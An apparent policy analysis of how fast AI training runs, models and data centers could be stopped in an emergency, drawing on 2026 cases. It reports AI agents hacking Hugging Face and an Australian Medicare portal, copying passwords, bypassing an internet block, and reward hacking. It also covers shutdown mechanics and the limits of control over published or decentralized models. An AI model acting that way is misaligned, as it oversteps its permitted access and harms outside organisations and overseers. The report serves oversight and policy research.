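OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. On June 27 its staff worked out fairly accurately what was happening, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the more serious discovery of July 5, OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

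Much of the early delay therefore came from OpenAI's failure to act on behavior its staff had already noticed. The company had the evidence and full control of the machines, but its staff judged the behavior tolerable. A government official who received the same alert would have understood less of it and had more people to consult.

Accounts differ on when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says "earlier this week", which means July 12 at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11. The weekend may have slowed its response, since Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

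The start date is also uncertain. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That would mean the activity began on July 9, two days before the first break-in that OpenAI records.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its investigators had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server.

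In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but the two companies had to compare evidence to identify the attacker. If the victim had been a small hospital with no forensic team, that might have taken much longer.

By July 20 the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, so a shutdown order could no longer have limited it. An order could still have prevented further harm, because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI was also still finding copies to stop, and it shut down one more checkpoint from the same model family on July 29.

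*White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. No federal shutdown order appears to have followed, so the case provides little evidence of how fast the government would decide to issue one.

Outside investigators checked only part of this history. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two people from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The account of the May and June warnings and of the response after July 19 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. That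 account is more believable because it includes mistakes that embarrass the company, though OpenAI may have left out others.

### The Australian Medicare case

On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face breach. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website.

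OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and almost four more to report it, 84 days in all. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before reporting it, but should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

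The news then moved slowly through the government. Staff read the email in a public inbox on September 11, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Albanese's office heard over the weekend of September 19, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, more than a week after staff read the email.

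OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the low stakes probably explain some of the slowness. If an agent had switched off hospital equipment, someone would have noticed the same day. But an agent that copied passwords for later use could go unnoticed for as long as this one did.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

Both incidents involved the same company, and one led to the discovery of the other. A company that searches its old records will find old incidents, which have long delays. If it catches an agent within an hour and nothing outside the company is damaged, the public may never hear about it. The known delays are therefore longer than the typical delay. But they also exclude incidents that nobody has found yet, which have the longest delays.

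Companies may also be more willing to disclose an incident after a rival has done so. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. The two cases are good evidence that delays of weeks can happen at a leading developer, but not of how common such delays are.

They also don't show whether China would be faster, since neither involved a Chinese developer. State ownership of the data center might not have helped, because OpenAI already controlled the test and still missed what its agents were doing.

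### Reporting deadlines

Reporting laws set the latest time at which a company that knows about an incident must tell officials.

| Rule | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on reporting network security incidents | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
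| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Newsom administration's plan for California | 48 hours | Recommendation |
| H.R. 9917 | 15 days | Pending in the House |

China's deadlines are far shorter, but they cover a different kind of event. They apply to anyone who runs a network when an incident is large enough, such as a leak of a million people's personal information, while the American rules in the table apply to AI developers. A 2022 federal law is closer to the Chinese measures. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack, but that duty depends on a detailed rule that the government has delayed.

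California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the California, New York and Illinois laws might all miss such a case. Three of the laws' four incident categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may have to investigate before it can tell whether an incident qualifies, and by then it is too late to give officials early warning.

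Even a law that covered both incidents would have had a modest effect. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face link within a day, sooner than any American deadline for developers would normally require. In the Medicare case, the news would have come more than three weeks earlier under a 48-hour rule, but the intrusion would already have been two months old.

Requiring victims to report an attack within four hours could help more, but only if officials who heard about an unexplained attack then asked every large developer to search its records. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16, and no public account suggests that this led anyone to OpenAI sooner.

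### What officials did in exercises

No government has publicly faced a large AI emergency, so the best evidence on the decision to give an order comes from exercises. RAND, an American research organization, has run the largest known series. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND game about rogue AI agents, played in four two-hour sessions starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as the president's security advisers and heard that an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

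The players wanted to shut down infected machines and isolate data centers that the attackers might have taken over. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether a wide shutdown was even possible, or what it would do to the economy. They thought the government had no plan for a wide shutdown and would need help from the companies that built or ran the machines.

The players disagreed about how to respond because that depended on who was responsible. Some wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped, and they could hardly do both. Isolating suspect data centers was one of the few steps they considered sensible whoever was to blame, which suggests that officials could prepare an order to do so before they know the cause.

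The following year, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players knew the source from the start but lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on what the developer told them.

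In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Afterward, the officials wanted to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its June decision and is writing rules for when staff must escalate an incident and who may stop a test.

These games show what experienced people worry about, but they don't measure how fast a government would act. The discussion ends after two hours, and nobody loses money or a job over a wrong choice. No comparable exercise with Chinese officials appears to be public.

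### China in the scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a well-known source for the idea that China can concentrate its AI work quickly. In the story, the Chinese government nationalizes AI research in mid-2026. It unites the leading companies behind one developer, gives that group almost half of the country's AI computing and builds a huge data center beside a nuclear power plant.

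A government that had done this would have far fewer places to reach in an emergency. But the scenario uses invented events to explore how a race might unfold, and it did not test whether Chinese officials could stop a model. Ownership records from 2026 show no such concentration, so the scenario is no reason to think that China could order a shutdown faster today.

### The cost of being wrong

Once officials suspect a particular model, they still have to weigh the harm it might do against the more visible harm of stopping it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt businesses' work overnight. A survey in the same article found that 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organizations without a tested way to stop an active AI agent. Kiteworks, the software company behind the survey,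 has a commercial interest in such worries, but the result suggests that many customers would be badly prepared for a shutdown.

An order to halt all advanced models might also hurt the people fighting the attack, by taking away their AI tools along with the attacker's. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyze the break-in within hours, after commercial models had refused to process the attacker's commands. Some of RAND's players expected to need AI to defend against AI.

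Uncertainty about the cause makes these costs harder to justify. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unknown model is causing $2 billion of damage a day, that each of five developers is equally likely to be responsible, and that stopping one developer's models costs $1 billion a day. If officials know the source, stopping it saves twice what it costs. If they don't, stopping all five costs $5 billion a day to prevent $2 billion of damage, and stopping one at random costs $1 billion to prevent an average of $400 million. They would then do better to wait until they have traced the source, even though the damage continues at $2 billion a day. If the danger were a large loss of life, they would have good reason to stop all five at once.

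Officials sometimes must first find out whether there is an attack. Giella reports that when outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November 2026, the government investigated and concluded that they were not a cyberattack. A shutdown order issued before that conclusion would have caused a second disruption without stopping any attack.

State involvement can make officials more reluctant to act. In the European exercise, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and damaging an asset it had paid for. Chinese officials could face this problem more often than American ones, so central ownership might make an order harder to decide on, even if it also made the order easier to deliver. American officials would face a milder version with companies that supply the government or support the stock market.

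Both governments also worry about falling behind in AI. When RAND gave American players a scenario in which China had launched a crash AI program, they often wanted to help US companies go faster, with more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data (RAND, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). An adviser who proposed stopping those companies would be arguing against that instinct. Chinese officials may worry even more about falling behind, since their companies have much less computing power and could find it harder to make up lost time.

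The fear of falling behind a rival is mostly misplaced for a short, narrow shutdown. A 100-day training run that stops for three days and resumes from a checkpoint finishes about three days late. But in an open-ended halt to all advanced AI work, a rival that kept going could gain months, so each government might refuse to stop unless the other did. RAND's players wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before this kind of emergency, because they doubted that anyone could arrange one during a crisis.

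## Engineering evidence: how long it takes to stop a training run or a data center

Stopping a training run or a data center should usually take minutes once the people at the controls decide to obey an order. There appears to be no public record of how long an emergency shutdown of a large AI data center takes, so the times below combine measurements from ordinary failures with estimates. They exclude the time needed to detect a problem, decide on a shutdown and deliver the order, which took days or weeks in the OpenAI cases.

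| Way to stop | Steps | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking access | Refuse requests for the model, cancel work already accepted, have each cloud platform do the same | Minutes at the developer, about four hours with the clouds | Estimate; Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 |
| Ending jobs | Turn off automatic restarts, save a checkpoint if wanted, end the programs, check that the chips are idle | Under ten minutes | Estimate, including a measured 18 seconds for the save |
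| Disconnecting the network | Close the outside lines or the links between chips | Minutes by remote control, hours if someone has to travel | Estimate |
| Cutting the power | Disconnect the grid supply, the batteries and the generators | Minutes with the operator's help, perhaps a day or more without it | Estimate |

### Blocking access and ending jobs

An AI company's servers check a customer's account before they pass a request to the model. To block a model, engineers would set those servers to refuse every request for it, much as the servers already refuse requests from customers who exceed their usage limits. *Beyond Training* found such limits in use at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The engineers would also have to cancel work the company had already accepted, such as an agent's half-finished task or a batch of thousands of questions.

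A training run is easy to interrupt. Its chips may exchange results every couple of seconds, so if one stops, the others soon stall. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training those models, says that a single GPU failure may force the entire job to restart.

Developers have built software that restarts interrupted training runs, so interrupting a run is not enough to keep it stopped. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a Korean model called Solar Open in late 2025. When a run failed, the software typically tried to restart it about 11 minutes later. Only a third of the 12 series of retries succeeded, but if an engineer had unplugged one machine, the run could still have resumed on a spare. To stop a run for good, someone has to cancel it through the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines.

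Five organizations shared the monitoring of that cluster: a telecom company, the model's developer, Lablup, Nvidia's Korean office and a storage supplier. In an emergency, officials might take longer to find out which of them could stop the job than that organization would take to stop it.

### Why a training run can resume

A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the training software's record of how it has been adjusting them. Each checkpoint of Solar Open, a fairly large model, took up about 1.3 terabytes. Each machine wrote part of the checkpoint to a shared storage system, and the whole save took about 18 seconds.

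To resume, the software first assigns machines to the job and sets up communication between the chips. It then loads the checkpoint and the training data. *FFTrainer* (2025), which proposes a faster method, cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs took nearly 17 minutes, and the chips could not load the model until that was done. Lablup's cluster took an average of 33 minutes to load everything. A much smaller model in *PHOENIX* (2026), another study of faster recovery, took 2.5 minutes to restart on 64 machines, plus the time to repeat lost work.

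Developers have plenty of practice handling interruptions to training runs. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. It planned 47 of them, for maintenance or to change the data or settings. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the other 419. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant intervention by staff.

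The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. If that figure covers the same 54 days, the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes, including the repeated work and the restart. Larger clusters have more parts that can fail, and Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. The developers of the newest models therefore have even more reason to make restarts quick.

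Chinese developers also deal with faults in large clusters. ByteDance built a system called Minder to identify them in its clusters, which have more than 10,000 GPUs. Engineers in both countries therefore know how to stop and restart large jobs, and the technical step of stopping a job probably takes about as long in China as in the United States.

### What a sudden stop costs

Suppose a training run uses N chips and saves a checkpoint every T minutes. An unplanned stop is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average T/2 minutes have passed since the last one. Every chip has to repeat that work, which makes the average loss:

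N × T/2 chip-minutes

For most of the Solar Open run, 480 chips (N) were in use and progress was saved every 133.5 minutes (T). The formula gives 480 × 133.5/2 = 32,040 chip-minutes, or 534 chip-hours, so each chip would have to repeat about 67 minutes of work. Lablup measured an average loss of 59 minutes across 23 abnormal stops. That figure may be a little lower because staff ended some runs soon after a save.

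A developer can lose less work by saving more often, but each save briefly interrupts the chips. If a save takes S minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and it fails every M minutes on average, then roughly S/T of the time is lost to saving and T/(2M) to repeating work. The total is smallest when T is the square root of 2SM. For an 18-second save and a failure every 56 hours, the best interval is about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the developers used. They shortened theirs to 81.5 minutes in the last phase of training.

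Even on a huge cluster, the loss is small compared with the cost of the run. With 100,000 chips and a save every 133.5 minutes, an unplanned stop would waste about 111,000 chip-hours on average. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is about $280,000, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing each day.

Operators can avoid most of that loss if they have a minute to save before they stop. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that added the ability to save before stopping after it lost a lot of work in earlier training. In an emergency, staff might skip the save, for example if they suspected the model was interfering with the shutdown. The formula suggests that officials need not hesitate over the lost work.

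### Disconnecting the network

Lablup's cluster had physically separate networks for linking the chips, connecting the machines to storage, and carrying management traffic. Cutting the links between chips would have halted training within seconds. Cutting the storage network might not have affected training until the next save, up to two and a quarter hours later, because the machines had already copied the training data into their own memory.

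Staff disconnecting everything should leave the management network until last, because they need it to send commands to the machines and to see whether the machines have stopped.

If an AI agent is attacking other companies, the most important step is to cut the data center's outside network lines. The operator's network staff can do this remotely in minutes. Officials working without the operator would have to find every telecom company that serves the building, and a large data center usually has several lines so that it stays connected if one fails.

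### Why cutting the grid supply may not be enough

Data centers have batteries and generators because the grid sometimes fails. When the voltage drops, the batteries take over immediately and power the machines until the generators start. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning wheel connected to a diesel engine.

Generators can run for as long as they have fuel. A day or two is a reasonable guess for a site with full tanks, and trucks can bring more fuel. Some training sites may have less backup, since a run that saves checkpoints loses little work in an outage. Officials with the legal power to cut off a data center's electricity may still need the operator to shut down its on-site supply.

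A grid disturbance in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest groups of data centers, showed how well the backup works. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the event. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning-protection device on a high-voltage line failed, and automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service. This caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second.

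About 1,500 megawatts of data-center load left the grid because the data centers' own controls switched to backup power, not because an electricity company disconnected it. After three disturbances within a minute, some of these controls keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. Most of the load, about 1,260 megawatts, left at the third disturbance and stayed off the grid for hours. From the grid, the data centers would have appeared to shut down, but their machines were presumably still running.

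### The danger of dropping large loads

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use from moment to moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the grid's frequency rises because generation exceeds demand, and the voltage rises because less power is flowing. Power Magazine explains that generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce their output further.

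The 2024 event did little harm. The frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and settled in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7 percent above its reference level, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting the voltage.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure on another Virginia line. PJM, which runs the grid there and in several other states, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of data-center load disconnected without warning. The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second wave. PJM lost nearly 4 percent of its total load and took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. The standards allow 30 minutes.

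If AI chips everywhere used as much power as CoreWeave's, 3,800 megawatts would power about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 18 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. An order to switch off all advanced AI computing at once could therefore cause a bigger drop than the one in July.

Stopping a large training run would still put the grid at risk if the power stayed connected, because chips use much less electricity when they are idle. Meta found that starting or stopping the whole Llama 3 job could instantly change its data center's power use by tens of megawatts. At the largest sites now, the change could be hundreds of megawatts. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that drops in large loads happen within seconds, which leaves grid operators little or no time to respond. In May, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning,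 Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) told the industry to take seven actions against such risks.

Officials could reduce the risk by warning the grid operator first and stopping sites in groups. In a hypothetical case where they removed 10,000 megawatts of demand in groups of 500 megawatts, five minutes apart, the last group would stop 95 minutes after the first. That delay matters if an attack is doing damage every minute, but it is much shorter than the four days OpenAI spent tracing the Hugging Face attack. Officials would need similar care when they let the sites reconnect, because a sudden increase in demand can also unbalance the grid.

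China's government may have an advantage here, since it controls the electricity companies and could instruct them and the state telecoms together. In the United States, officials would have to coordinate private data centers with grid operators like PJM. New American standards might help with accidental disconnections. Federal regulators have told NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centers by the end of 2026, but NERC doesn't expect to set the voltage and frequency changes that a site must tolerate until 2027.

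### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026. Perez reports that Anthropic revealed two of its delays only in August. In February, it rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. To roll back a model, a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and discards the training done since. In April, Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practices and receives scores.

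Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which revealed these delays, also says that the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On August 18, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's publication about the model it was preparing to release.

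OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped the affected run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any inference that let them use tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

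Neither company stopped all its computing. The August pause at OpenAI covered only one kind of training, and the September pause did not cover ordinary answers that used no tools. Customers could still use both companies' services, and the companies may have moved the paused projects' chips to other work.

None of these accounts includes how long the chips took to stop after the decision to pause. The length of a pause is almost no help in estimating this, because a company can end a job in five minutes and keep it stopped for two weeks. OpenAI announced the September pause within five days of the incident, but that period also includes the time its staff spent investigating and deciding.

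Most of the lost computing time comes from the length of the pause. If 100,000 chips stood idle for three days, the developer would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, about 65 times the average loss from the sudden stop. A company that resists an order is therefore probably more worried about when it can restart than about losing the work since its last checkpoint.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting any worried member of staff start a short halt, with longer halts needing approval from increasingly senior people. This would make pauses faster to begin without making long ones too easy. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to show the board why it was safe. Under this rule, an OpenAI employee could have stopped the hacking test in June, when the on-call team advised that it could continue.

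### Which emergency measures exist

Barnett and colleagues list emergency measures for when an AI system is spreading or a criminal is using one for a large cyberattack. Officials would first trace the system to particular machines, for example through its internet addresses, though Barnett and colleagues warn that this could be effectively impossible. To keep the system from spreading, cloud providers, banks and online job sites could check that their customers were real people. The government could also tell the public not to help the system.

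The paper also proposes automatic safeguards in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to keep a failure in one place from spreading. If an AI system had escaped onto personal computers, the remaining options would be much more destructive. The paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyber weapons. Any of these could also disable hospitals and the computers people were using to respond.

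*Beyond Training* examines 20 less drastic controls on models already in use. It rates the technology needed for 15 of them as available in commercial products. This rating does not mean that the products would satisfy a regulator or withstand a determined opponent. The author rated all 20 controls, and a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Slow, suspend or end a customer's access | In commercial use |
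| Inspect data centers, or restrict computing inside them | No technical obstacle, according to Barnett and colleagues |
| Prove which model ran, using secure hardware | Hardware exists, but major AI services don't offer this; two to three years away |
| Control use through features built into the chips | No working prototype in 2025 |
| Measure the electricity used by each request as a form of oversight | Speculative |
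| Disable electronics or parts of the grid to stop an escaped system | Suggested only for research |

Both papers consider whether a measure is possible but don't estimate how long it would take to carry out. A control could exist for years without anyone practicing how to use it in an emergency.

Controls built into chips might eventually let officials shut down AI systems without the operator. The Indian Express (2026) reports that redesigning chips to add these controls could take years, and that hackers might hijack a kill switch. A company's existing controls carry some of the same risk, but a flaw built into millions of chips would be harder to repair.

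### How an outsider could check

Outsiders went months without noticing Anthropic's February and April delays, so they could hardly have confirmed them. An inspector would need evidence from the data center itself to confirm that a training run had stopped.

Electricity use is the easiest evidence to collect from a distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests disconnecting a data center from both its main and backup supplies, then checking how much power it draws. Inspectors would also need to know what generators it has, and might use thermal cameras to look for heat. Readings from the grid meter alone are inadequate. In Virginia in July 2024, they would have shown a huge fall in demand while data centers ran on backup power.

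Detailed power readings might also show what kind of work the chips were doing. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) found that GPU power stayed steady during training and dropped quickly while the software saved checkpoints. If a site's meter showed such a drop every two hours and then only low, flat use, the run probably stopped. The pattern is harder to see in a building with many customers, and a dishonest operator could disguise it by running other work.

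Network traffic is better evidence about inference than about training. Requests from the public and the answers to them pass through a data center's external connections, so a sudden fall in traffic would suggest that the service had closed, but it would not show that training had stopped.

Inspectors on site can see more, such as staff unplugging particular machines while the rest of the building keeps working, and they can leave cameras to check that nobody plugs the machines back in. Traveling to the site and getting permission to enter could take hours or days, much longer than the shutdown. A single visit would also be weak evidence that training was still stopped the next day, because a cluster like Lablup's could load a checkpoint and resume in about half an hour.

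Checking a shutdown would be hardest if one government wanted proof that the other had stopped. *Beyond Training* rates 17 of its 20 controls as inadequate, and none as adequate, when a well-resourced state runs the model. An American or Chinese official who doubted the other country's shutdown would have to rely mainly on power readings, thermal images and inspectors inside the building.

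## Computing and model copies that a national order does not reach

Even if every data center operator in a country obeyed a shutdown order within minutes, some of the AI systems and training runs that officials wanted to stop could continue. Other people might have copies of a model, or its developer might be renting computers abroad. A training run might use computers in several countries, with no single company in charge.

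### Published models

Nobody can recall a published model, but officials could order Hugging Face and similar sites to take the files down, which would slow new users' access to them. People who already had the weights could pass them on or retrain the model slightly and give it another name. A cloud company told to stop the original might not recognize the altered version.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." That is true of small models, but the leading published models take up about a terabyte, far too much for a phone. One could still fit in the memory of a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Such a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a criminal group or a small company might be able to afford.

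Running the model on a large scale takes much more hardware. If one machine could run 200 agents at once (an invented figure), someone who wanted 100,000 agents would need 500 machines, or 4,000 chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a study of how new training methods affect government control of AI, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue that publishing a model doesn't give everyone its full power, because most people can't afford the specialized clusters needed to run it at scale. Governments can still act against the owners of those clusters.

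AI computing may be getting harder to detect. *Beyond Training* points out that many newer models use only part of their weights for each request, so the chips running them exchange less data and the work looks more like ordinary computing. Many small installations could together do as much as one large one while each stayed too small to attract attention. Officials could probably close the large services that offered a published model, but they would miss many of its smaller users.

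Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models more often than American developers do. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have released the weights of leading models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. However, ByteDance keeps the main models behind Doubao private, and Meta published Llama 3. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyze the July 2026 break-in, is one of Zhipu's published models. If Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, neither Zhipu nor the Chinese government could have switched it off.

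China's influence over its developers is therefore most useful before they publish a model. Officials can keep a model out of other people's hands by persuading the company to hold it back, but they can do very little after its release. The American government would have the same problem with a published Chinese model. It could tell American cloud companies to stop running the model, but it would have no control over copies in other countries.

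### Data centers in other countries

Chinese companies rent computing abroad, especially in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, partly to use Nvidia chips that American export rules keep out of China. There appears to be no reliable public figure for how much they rent. The estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing leaves out many of these chips, because they often belong to the foreign landlord or cloud company.

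Beijing could stop much of this work by ordering the tenant to end it. If ByteDance were training a model in Malaysia, its engineers in China could probably end the job remotely, and the company has too much business at home to ignore an order. But if the engineers had lost control of the system, Chinese officials could not cut the site's power or telecom lines as they could in Inner Mongolia. They would have to ask Malaysia, which could refuse or insist on investigating first. Malaysia could also keep Chinese inspectors out, so Beijing might have to take the company's word that the job had stopped.

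American companies own many of the foreign data centers they use, including in Europe and Asia, and can control much of the work in them from the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect worldwide, and no public account suggests that American officials needed another government's help.

A host government might resist an order that did more damage. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week later. A court could order an American company's local subsidiary to keep a hospital's AI system running, leaving the company with conflicting orders from two governments.

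Some European customers have prepared for that conflict. Amazon has built a separate cloud in Germany, staffed by European Union residents and designed to keep working if disconnected from the rest of Amazon. The US government could still give Amazon an order, but the people able to carry it out would be in Germany and subject to German law.

OpenAI announced in 2025 that G42, an Emirati technology company, would build a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. American officials could call the two operators, who could stop the computing jobs. If the Emirati government wanted the machines to keep running, it could put other staff in charge, though they would need the passwords and a copy of whatever model they wanted to run. The United States could threaten to refuse export licenses for more chips, but that would do little to stop the chips already there from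 running.

### One company, many sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways to split a training run across sites. In distributed training, one company coordinates the work at several distant sites. In decentralized training, different owners contribute computers and nobody is in overall control. Both rely on the same technical advance, which reduces how often the sites must communicate.

In the usual method, every site has a copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the sites combine their results after every step. With the newer methods, each site takes many steps alone. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others. If θ is the shared set of weights at the start of a round, and θᵣ is what site r has at the end, the update is:

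Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of all the Δᵣ)

The number α controls how far the shared model moves each round. If each site takes 500 steps before sharing instead of one, the sites communicate 500 times less often, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) developed a version of DiLoCo that can tolerate failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was used to train a model with 12 billion parameters, or weights, in four American regions. It used 236 times less network capacity than ordinary distributed training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center. If a data center failed, the run would lose only that site's work since the last exchange.

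If an order reached only one of the four sites, the other three would continue, whereas in an ordinary run the remaining chips would soon stall. Google could still stop all four, so officials would need to call one company and make sure it stopped every site.

Companies have a reason to train this way because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centers first. If some sites were abroad, the host governments could make it harder to shut down a run that an American or Chinese company controlled.

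### Many owners and no one in charge

Decentralized training could be much harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer network in which computers coordinate directly, check one another's work and replace any machine that drops out. Officials would have no obvious company to contact. They could shut down the participants in their own country, but the others could keep training and accept new members.

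As of 2025, no training system had reached that point. The networks studied still had a center, either a server that combined the results or an organization that assigned the work. The largest models trained this way had about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size.

The models have since grown. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Anyone could join, but participants were expected to have at least eight B200 chips. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time, then compressed its update more than 146-fold before sharing it. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023.

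Training computation is roughly six calculations for every parameter and every token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ calculations

The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used about 80 times as much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, estimates that the Covenant run used about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He considers the technology important to watch but "a long way from the frontier" (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

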